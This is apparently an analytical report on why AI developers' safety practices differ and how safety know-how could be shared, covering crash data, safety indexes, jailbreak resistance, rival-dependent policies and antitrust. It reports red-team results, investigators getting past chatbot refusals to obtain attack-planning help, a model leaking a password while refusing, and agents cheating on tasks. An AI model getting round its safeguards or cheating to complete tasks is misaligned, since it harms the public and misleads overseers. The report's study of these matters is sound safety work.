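Liability works much better for smaller accidents. Suppose a faulty agent could do $10 billion of damage, the victims could prove who was responsible, and a project would reduce the chance of that damage by one percentage point. The project would be worth $100 million to both society and the company. Private incentives may therefore be fairly good for accidents that a developer could survive and pay for, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, and weakest for the disasters that most worry people in AI safety.

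### Crash data at self-driving car companies

The optimistic argument is stronger for self-driving cars, because passengers are among the first to suffer if a car is unsafe, and crashes are common enough for companies to learn from. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who work with crash and near-crash records, to find out why the companies rarely share them.

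Autonomous vehicle (AV) companies kept their crash data private mostly because of incentives. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive edge for their companies. The data also contains knowledge about the machine-learning models and infrastructure a company uses to improve safety, and a useful dataset takes a lot of work to build. Sharing was politically fraught even between teams in the same company. "The core of AV market competition involves who has that crash data," Sandhaus says in *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025). He had expected the companies to have much more in common, but each had built its own dataset.

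This is good evidence that people in the industry see safety data as valuable, so it supports the second premise for cars. It is much weaker evidence that exclusivity makes companies invest more, because a company would be just as reluctant to share records it would have collected anyway. Its cars need cameras and sensors to drive, and it has to investigate crashes for its own protection, so much of the raw data would exist even if the company expected no advantage over rivals. Exclusivity is most likely to matter for the costly step of turning those recordings into labelled examples that improve the next version.

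Hoarding data also deprives other companies of examples of rare events, which are the hardest thing for a driving system to learn. Sandhaus and colleagues cite earlier research in which object detectors trained without enough unusual cases found only about 13 percent of the objects, on average. If one company's car has encountered a fallen mattress on a motorway, every other company may have to wait until its own car encounters one. Official reports don't supply the missing examples, because they often require little more than the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt.

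Twelve interviews are not enough to show how much of this secrecy gives companies a reason to do safety work and how much only protects the results. A rule requiring companies to share detailed crash records would be a better test. If they then cut back on labelling and analysing crashes, exclusivity had been motivating that work, but if they carried on as before, it had mostly been keeping useful data from their competitors.

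If AI developers had to share their safety work, they would probably cut back on some kinds more than others. Records of attacks that steal business customers' data resemble crash data, because these customers want protection and will go elsewhere without it. A company that had to share those records might collect fewer. Records of people trying to build weapons attract few customers, so keeping them from rivals makes the industry somewhat less safe and probably encourages little extra investment.

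## Uneven safety across developers

Hoarding safety know-how does more harm when some developers are much less safe than others without it. Several groups compared developers in 2025 and 2026, and all found large gaps in safety.

### What the Safety Index measures

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded this evidence. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then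 averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Score | Grade | Published a safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
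| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

On this scale, an F is worth 0, a C 2 and an A 4. The best grade in existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people, was a D+.

A low grade can mean that a company does little about safety or that it discloses little. The institute relied mostly on public information and could not check companies' claims. It also left out practices that companies rarely disclose, such as their security measures for model weights. Some indicators reward disclosure itself, including whether a company answered the survey, so xAI probably lost marks for not answering, regardless of its safety work. The institute also warns that Chinese developers may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government regulates them differently.

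### How hard the models are to break

The UK government avoids the disclosure problem by having experts attack the models. For the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, experts were timed as they searched for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to find one for a leading model, using an attack that was already public. For another leading model, released six months later, they needed a new attack and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

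That figure includes six months of progress as well as the gap between a careful developer and a careless one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives rough times for two other comparisons.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
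| Latest models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

At the end of 2025, then, the gap between developers was nearer tenfold than fortyfold.

Later tests also found wide gaps. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It reported that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300, and Grok for just $24 in its weakest domain. Both models broke at these low prices even though Google DeepMind's score in the Safety Index is three times xAI's, so a company's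 grade for its practices can be a poor guide to how well its models resist attack.

The newest figures, from the testing company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, suggest a smaller gap between Google and OpenAI. The tracker estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4 percent with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, it was 2.9 percent with Astra and 6.2 percent with Neon.

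Such differences grow when an attacker keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts to get help with chemical weapons would have a 25 percent chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 69 percent chance with Neon. The range across the whole industry is wider. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4 percent succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

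Leading developers' safeguards can also fail. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a covert test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first to help with violence or with damaging infrastructure. The investigators then spent under 12 hours on each one and obtained information that the office judged viable for planning an attack. Developers may guard these topics less heavily than biological weapons.

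### Know-how, money or will

Hard-to-copy know-how is one possible reason for these gaps. A lagging developer might instead lack the money for good safeguards or have little interest in them.

A lack of know-how explains little of the difference between companies' scores in the Safety Index. Two of its domains, governance and information sharing, contain 14 of the 37 indicators, and a company needs no hard-to-copy know-how to do well on any of the 14. It can publish a whistleblowing policy or sign the European Union's code of practice for AI without learning anything from Anthropic. Based on the letter grades, these two domains account for about two-fifths of Anthropic's lead over xAI.

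Safety frameworks are also easy to imitate because five companies have published theirs, yet four companies still had none. The Future of Life Institute presents its recommendations as ways to improve a score "with relatively modest effort", but one of them, that xAI build a substantial safety team, seems to require a lot of effort.

Positions in the index can also change quickly. In about half a year, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after describing its approach to risk in more detail and running more evaluations, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models. The most likely explanation is that safety was not a priority. xAI has raised billions of dollars, so it could afford a safety team, and companies don't usually lose know-how in six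 months, though a company that loses its safety staff might.

It is harder to say why some safeguards resist attack better than others. The AI Security Institute concludes that their strength depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into building, testing and deploying them, and much less on the model's general ability. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (*R*² = 0.097). Davies likewise credits the recent improvement to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to smarter models.

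A lagging developer therefore can't just wait for its models to improve. But the finding does not separate the effect of money from that of know-how, because companies acquire know-how through effort. The developer of a model that holds out for seven hours may have had a large safety budget, or a smaller one and a team that had already made the expensive mistakes elsewhere.

Differences within one company are more informative because its teams can in principle draw on the same know-how. The model that resisted requests about biological misuse for 5 hours resisted other harmful requests for only 10 minutes. Its developer evidently knew how to build a strong safeguard and had chosen where to use it. That choice depends on more than willingness, because a topic with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying customers.

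Google had the skill to build probes for Gemini and the money to run them, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that were cheap to break. Google's models also differ widely in how often they cheat to complete a task. Gray Swan recorded cheating in 8.0 percent of runs with Gemini 4 Neon, while *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so something about those two companies, whether skill or priorities, seems to carry over from one model to the next.

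Money probably matters most for small developers. Labelled examples, safety staff and people paid to attack its models cost a small company about as much as a large one, and the small company has less revenue to cover them. However, the Future of Life Institute's experts say Mistral's leaders play down the most serious risks, so Mistral might not spend a larger budget on safety.

FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside its leaderboard. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so meeting it requires no new discoveries. A lagging developer would still have to rebuild each defence for its own model, so missing know-how probably affects how long catching up takes more than whether a developer tries.

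### Models that anyone can download

Borrowed know-how would only partly solve the safety problems of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model can turn off any classifiers around it and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't fix a weakness in a copy on someone else's computer. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Some open-weight models may also be distilled copies of closed models, without the safeguards that surrounded the originals.

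If Anthropic shared everything it knows about classifiers, DeepSeek and Mistral could protect the chat services they run themselves, but they could not stop people from misusing the same models at home. Know-how about training would help more. The AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain material from a model's training data can keep it from learning dangerous skills while leaving harmless skills intact. Nobody yet knows how precise or effective this is in practice, and a determined user might be able to teach the model the missing material.

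Anyone comparing the safety of models must decide whether to count safeguards that can be removed, such as filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that leaves them out for open-weight models, because a motivated attacker would remove them. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever protections those include. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models also did worst in a comparison of how models behave as agents. Weaker safety training is probably part of the reason, since classifiers that block dangerous questions have little effect on how an agent behaves during an ordinary task.

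### Five developers, one accident

We can use invented numbers to see what the gap costs. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵ = 4.9%

The table shows what happens if some of them become ten times safer, which lowers their own risk to 0.1 percent.

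| Developers that become ten times safer | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| One | 4.0% |
| Four | 1.4% |
| All five | 0.5% |

If five developers pose equal risks, making one of them ten times safer cuts the total risk by less than a fifth when the others can't copy its methods. If four become ten times safer, the fifth accounts for most of the remaining risk.

Suppose that one developer has a 5 percent risk and the other four each have a 1 percent risk. The total risk is 8.7 percent. If one of the four becomes ten times safer, the total falls to 7.9 percent. If the laggard catches up with the other four, it falls to 4.9 percent. In this example, spreading know-how that four companies already have reduces the total risk far more than a breakthrough that stays with one of them.

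Real risks are not fully independent. Irregular's misconfigured exercises, for example, affected four developers. In the extreme case, a single shared fault causes every catastrophe, so the five developers either all fail or all escape, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 percent instead of 4.9. If one developer fixes the fault for itself, that chance stays at 1 percent, because the other four still fail together. Shared faults therefore make one developer's progress less valuable to the public.

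### Weakest links

Deliberate misuse works differently from accidents because an attacker can choose which model to use. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described goods with this structure in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In his example, the people of a low-lying island each build the stretch of dyke along their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Everyone's protection is therefore

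protection = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

where each *x* is the height of one person's stretch. If four people build to 3 metres and the fifth builds to 1 metre, everyone has 1 metre of protection. Hirshleifer compared this with ordinary public goods, for which contributions add up, and with "best-shot" goods, for which only the largest contribution counts.

| Kind of good | What sets the level for everyone | Closest case in AI safety |
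|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The total of all contributions | Accidents, if each developer's risk is small and independent |
| Weakest-link | The smallest contribution | Misuse, if attackers can switch models freely |
| Best-shot | The largest contribution | A safety method that every developer can copy |

The best version of a safety method can protect the users of every model only if other developers can easily copy it. Otherwise, each model has only the protection that its own developer managed to build, and an attacker can choose the least protected one. According to FAR.AI's figures from July, breaking Claude cost $14,000 and breaking Grok cost $24. Doubling the cost of breaking Claude would not have stopped an attacker for whose purpose Grok was capable enough.

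Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. An islander who builds her dike too low floods her own land as well as her neighbours', so islanders with similar needs will probably build dikes of similar height. AI developers are less alike. Most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, and a developer whose leaders doubt the danger will spend little on preventing it. The other developers then have less reason to spend more than it does.

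### When the leader matters most

The weakest safeguards matter less if they are on the least capable model. A small model that readily answers questions about viruses adds little danger if it provides no more information than a textbook.

Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that the most capable developer has a 4 percent risk and each of the other four has a 0.25 percent risk. The total is 5.0 percent, about the same as before. Making only the leader ten times safer now cuts the total to 1.4 percent, while making all four of the others ten times safer cuts it only to 4.1 percent. If danger is concentrated in the leading developer like this, that company's private know-how protects the public fairly well.

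The AI Security Institute makes a related argument about misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so it is very hard to ensure that every model with that ability has good safeguards. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. Governments and companies can use this delay, which some researchers call an "adaptation buffer", to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

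The delay may be short. The AI Security Institute also found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leader's safeguards can therefore matter a great deal when a new ability first appears but much less by the following year.

A safer leader may also draw customers away from riskier rivals, which would reduce harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. But customers who want help with an attack have no reason to switch to the safer model. Artificial Analysis launched its index in December 2026 partly to help buyers choose. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones, but it does not yet cover the safety of agents' actions.

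The leader can also set a standard. Once one company runs a weapons classifier cheaply on all its traffic, its rivals can't easily tell a regulator that nobody could do it. A strict rule would then give them a reason to catch up, but it would be hardest on small developers without the know-how to comply.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Weak safeguards can also spread between developers, because several have reserved the right to use weaker safeguards if a competitor does. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, six companies' safety policies compared risk with competitors' models in some form, though some did so only by implication.

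| Company | What its policy said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if it confirmed that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
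| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model was critical only if a threat could not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | Its thresholds depended on how much a model helped beyond public research and existing tools. |

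If a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, a company that refuses it pays for a safeguard and makes nobody much safer. Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitively reasonable but doubt that its conditions hold. The terrorist would have to know about the model with weaker safeguards and be able to switch to it easily. An open-weight model, for instance, may need computing equipment that the terrorist doesn't have. Using both models together would also have to give the terrorist no more help than using either one alone.

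The argument is weaker still for accidents. If two developers each run a 1 percent risk of losing control of a model, the total risk is almost 2 percent, and the first developer's risk doesn't excuse the second's.

Companies would also have to judge a competitor's model and safeguards correctly, usually without access to unpublished details. Even judging their own models is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company under commercial pressure could easily overrate its rival's model, underrate its rival's safeguards and conclude that it could relax its own.

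Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which safety standards could fall. In one, a single careless developer prompts the rest to cut their safeguards to stay competitive. In the other, each company accepts an increase in risk that looks small by itself, and the increases accumulate. If ten companies each added a tenth of a percentage point, the total risk would rise by about one percentage point. They also suggest that a company could increase its legal liability if it recognised a risk, guarded against it and later weakened the safeguard, because it could no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

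Commitments to pause have also weakened. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges. One of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". However, companies' written pledges don't always match what they do. In November 2026, after the index came out, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models without waiting for its rivals.

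When safety know-how is hard to copy, developers are more likely to be able to use policies that permit weaker safeguards in response to a rival. The longer the rival takes to build a good classifier, the longer its model stays on the market without one and other developers can cite it as a reason to relax. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but that requires little if the rival has almost no protection. The existence of such a policy does not prove that any company has weakened its safeguards.

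## Ways to pass on what a paper leaves out

A developer with good safeguards can help its rivals get them sooner by passing on some of its know-how directly. It can share records in confidence, test a rival's model, admit testers who also work for its rivals, or sell protection as a product. Governments can also make it disclose what it does.

### Confidential exchange

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on safety and security. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and dangerous capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks.

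The collections of jailbreaks are probably the most useful items. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged them, along with improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to build test datasets of biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or harmful ends. Both the jailbreaks and the datasets are data-bound know-how.

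The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including testing models, improving safeguards and generating synthetic training data to fix known weaknesses. A member that receives a thousand jailbreaks could turn them into training examples for a classifier, but it would still have to build the classifier itself.

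A company that shares this information shows its competitors how its safeguards failed, and a leak would also help attackers. The Forum notes that companies share less when they fear that regulators, competitors or courts will use the information against them. Its agreement therefore lets recipients use the information only for safety and security, but the full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the members enforce this.

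The Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gives no examples or numbers, and it has a reason to report success because the companies support it. The agreement also connects the developers that need it least. The Forum's members include the four highest-scoring companies in the Future of Life Institute's index but none of the other five. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

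Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that these three Forum members were also sharing information through it to detect distillation campaigns, which are attempts to copy their models. When a campaign uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of it, so pooling what they see should help. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists details worth sharing, such as traffic sources and hashed prompts. Two companies can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from text, to discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

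Only secrecy protects details like these, so a competitor can use them as soon as it learns them, but the companies have been cautious about sharing. According to Just Security, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

### Companies testing each other's models

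In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, after both had relaxed some of the models' safeguards. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Claude, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) summarises Anthropic's results for OpenAI's models.

| Tester | Models tested | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
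| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Followed the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them | Resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini; refused up to 70 percent of questions in tests of factual accuracy |
| Anthropic | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | o3 was the most robust | The other three cooperated with misuse more often, including by giving detailed help with making drugs |

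Some of the findings were specific enough to be useful. In one jailbreak test, Claude did better with its reasoning switched off. In another, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password and decided to return an empty reply, but then revealed the password while explaining its refusal. A developer can learn more from a transcript like that than from a score.

OpenAI says Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities. It also valued tests of situations it examined less often, such as whistleblowing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 improved on several of the weaknesses. This is poor evidence that the exercise helped, because OpenAI was already working on them and released GPT-5 about three weeks before the two companies published their findings.

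The exercise also gives some evidence of how well attack records carry over from one company's models to another's. OpenAI's red-teamers had found one set of prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and the company replayed the same prompts against Claude. Both Claude models resisted them better than o3 did. OpenAI says it would expect this from attacks designed for its own models, and that Claude may have other weaknesses the prompts don't reach. A model that withstands every jailbreak in a rival's collection, including the collections that Forum members exchange, may therefore still be vulnerable to others.

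Automatic scoring caused trouble too. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its grading software.

Testing each other's models gives away fewer secrets than sharing records, because each company can keep its tests and hand over only the findings. OpenAI found the tests in the exercise "straightforward to run" and thinks shared software would make future rounds easier. The larger drawback is that a competitor publishes your weaknesses, and you still have to work out how to fix them.

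Both companies tested only models that people were already using. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Testing before release would be more useful, since the developer could fix a weakness before any user encountered it.

### Testers who work for several companies

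An outside tester can use what it learned at one company to help another without breaking a confidence. Suppose it finds that one company's model has weaker safeguards when a long conversation switches language halfway through. It can run the same test on the next company's model and report only the result, without revealing where the idea came from.

A company can let a competitor's red-teamers test its models. This suits tacit knowledge, because the testers can use their skill without having to put it into words. It is like hiring them, except that they stay with their employer. The company that admits them has to provide access and staff time, and it risks a leak.

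Government institutes have done this kind of work for some time. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 and gave the company their findings. Testers can also spread a warning quickly, as Irregular did in July 2026. There is much less evidence that they spread skill, partly because their work is confidential. Confidentiality persuades companies to let testers in, but it also hides what they pass from one company to the next.

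Companies may show less to testers they don't trust. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence. A company in a dispute with the government, such as Anthropic, might reasonably hesitate to show these testers its weaknesses.

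Private auditors may soon do more of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with the White House that focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the signatories have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. Stan lists SpaceX as a signatory in place of xAI. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

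These audits would reach xAI and Nvidia, which do not belong to the Forum. How much know-how the audits pass on will depend on whether the same auditors work for several developers and on what they do. An auditor learns very little from checking that a company has a written policy, but a month spent attacking its model would teach them things that help the next client.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body of their own. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that their model is FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA sends examiners into the firms it oversees. If the AI body did the same,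 its examiners would see how several developers work.

### Selling protection

Arrow pointed out that knowledge is hard to sell because the buyer wants to see it before paying. A company can avoid this problem by selling a safety filter without revealing how it was built. The buyer runs the filter on its own traffic, counts what it catches and what it wrongly blocks, and decides whether it is worth the price.

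Some companies sell safety filters that work with other companies' models. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, for example, can screen text even for models that run outside Amazon's cloud. This works because the filter reads text, which any model can supply. An activation probe is harder to sell because the seller would need access to the internal states of the buyer's model.

The simplest way to buy a safeguard is to pay to use a model that already has it. A business that builds on Claude doesn't need its own weapons classifier, because Anthropic runs one. Businesses that use other companies' models can therefore get safeguards easily. A rival developer has more reason to hesitate before buying a competitor's safeguard, since it might have to send its users' conversations to that competitor.

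Selling has drawbacks for the maker too. An attacker posing as a customer could send the filter thousands of test prompts, learn which ones get past it, and use them on the maker's own model. The maker also gives up the advantage of being the only company with the filter. The company in the earlier worked example lost $50 million of profit from customers when rivals had its method, so licences would have to bring in at least that much. If a rival's accident would also hurt the company, the licences would need to bring in only $20 million, because making the rival safer is worth $30 million to the company.

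Free alternatives limit what a seller can charge. OpenAI, Alibaba and IBM give classifiers away, and Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and others formed an alliance in July that promises to build and share open tools. A paid service would have to offer something more, and frequent updates based on recent attacks seem the most likely option. The buyer would then benefit from the seller's attack records without receiving them.

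### Disclosure required by law

Laws can require developers to share information even if they would share nothing voluntarily. The main examples are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

| | California's act, as passed | European Union |
|---|---|---|
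| Main target | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models that could pose risks on a large scale |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents | Test models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents |
| Main reader | The public, or the state government for incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |

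Neither law requires companies to teach their rivals. California lets companies black out trade secrets and details that would weaken security if published, and these are often what a competitor most needs. A company might say in its framework that it tests whether each model can help with biological weapons, but it doesn't have to include the test questions. In Europe, companies give the fullest documents to a regulator that must protect confidential information.

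The laser builders Collins studied could not work from circuit diagrams alone. A rival's safety framework gives a developer even less guidance, because it mostly describes what the rival intends to do. The framework can still help a lagging developer see which protections it lacks, and help a regulator ask why it lacks them.

Incident reports have a different problem, which is that they can be due before the company understands what happened. California usually allows 15 days to file one. Anthropic revised its explanation of the summer's break-ins more than a month after first publishing it, so a report written within 15 days would probably have contained the wrong lesson.

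The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, and that requiring companies to report incidents does not make anyone able to respond to them. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would have to obey such rules, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but these objections seem sound.

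### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that cooperate on safety may worry about antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. As Felstead explains, they judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Exchanging jailbreaks would probably pass that test. An agreement to pause development is riskier, because a court could see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output.

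Uncertainty about antitrust law may do more damage than the law itself. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. An article in Just Security reports that company lawyers can't easily authorise researchers to contact their counterparts elsewhere, and that an official opinion often takes months. This discourages informal contact, such as the phone calls and visits that the laser builders relied on. The article's writers advised on a bill to change the law, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

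Others think antitrust law already leaves companies enough room to work together on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought the three companies could coordinate on safety without an antitrust waiver. Miller, a lawyer, also finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that there is more room for joint work than the debate suggests. By contrast, Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Anthropic's chief executive asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation.

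Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. The administration's view is in the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Companies could share a great deal of know-how without agreeing to slow down, so the objection is weaker against sharing alone.

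A July 2026 bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" about certain serious risks, including weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, which together cover most of what a paper leaves out. For example, one company could lend another an engineer for a month to help set up a classifier.

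Under the bill, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed risks. A recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned. Companies that wanted to delay a model together would first have to notify the Justice Department.

The bill looks unlikely to pass. In September, Claims Journal wrote that the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year were slim. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill.

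### Knowledge that helps with more than safety

The bill's requirement of an exclusive purpose could be hard to meet, because safety know-how often improves the product too. For example, Anthropic's cascade would make a rival's product cheaper and less annoying. The bill allows no more than "an insubstantial part" of an action to serve other purposes, so a court might have to decide whether those savings are insubstantial.

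The Forum's limits on use face a similar difficulty. A company can keep a shared dataset on a separate server, but a researcher who has learnt how a competitor reads its model's internal states can't forget it when she next works on performance. Warnings about dangerous capabilities may give away the most. A company that explains how it discovered its model was good at finding software flaws may also show others how to bring out that skill in another model.

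Sharing with foreign developers is harder still. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director asks for clear guidance on export controls as well as antitrust. Three of the five lowest-ranked companies in the Future of Life Institute's index are Chinese, and the Senate bill treats Chinese copying of American models as one of the risks companies should work together to prevent. Chinese developers will probably continue to get most of their American safety know-how from published papers and free tools.

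### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leading developer might share its know-how more willingly if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain between two states racing to build AI powerful enough to give the winner a large advantage. Each side benefits from research along the way, but some discoveries turn out to harm both. In the bargain, the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

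If the leader paid the laggard a single large sum to stop racing, the laggard could take the money and keep going. Regular payments fail because the leader pays only as long as the laggard could rejoin the race, and the leader pulls further ahead while the laggard waits. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to make a credible threat to rejoin, and the payments stop. A laggard that foresees this won't agree to begin with. Sharing discoveries avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible.

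A much simpler example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the leader starts 20 units of knowledge ahead and discovers 10 more each year, while the laggard does no research of its own. The laggard's threat to resume racing is believable only while the gap is 35 units or less. The table shows the gap under three arrangements.

| Year | Leader pays the laggard | Leader shares, and the laggard can use everything | Leader shares, and the laggard can use half |
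|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

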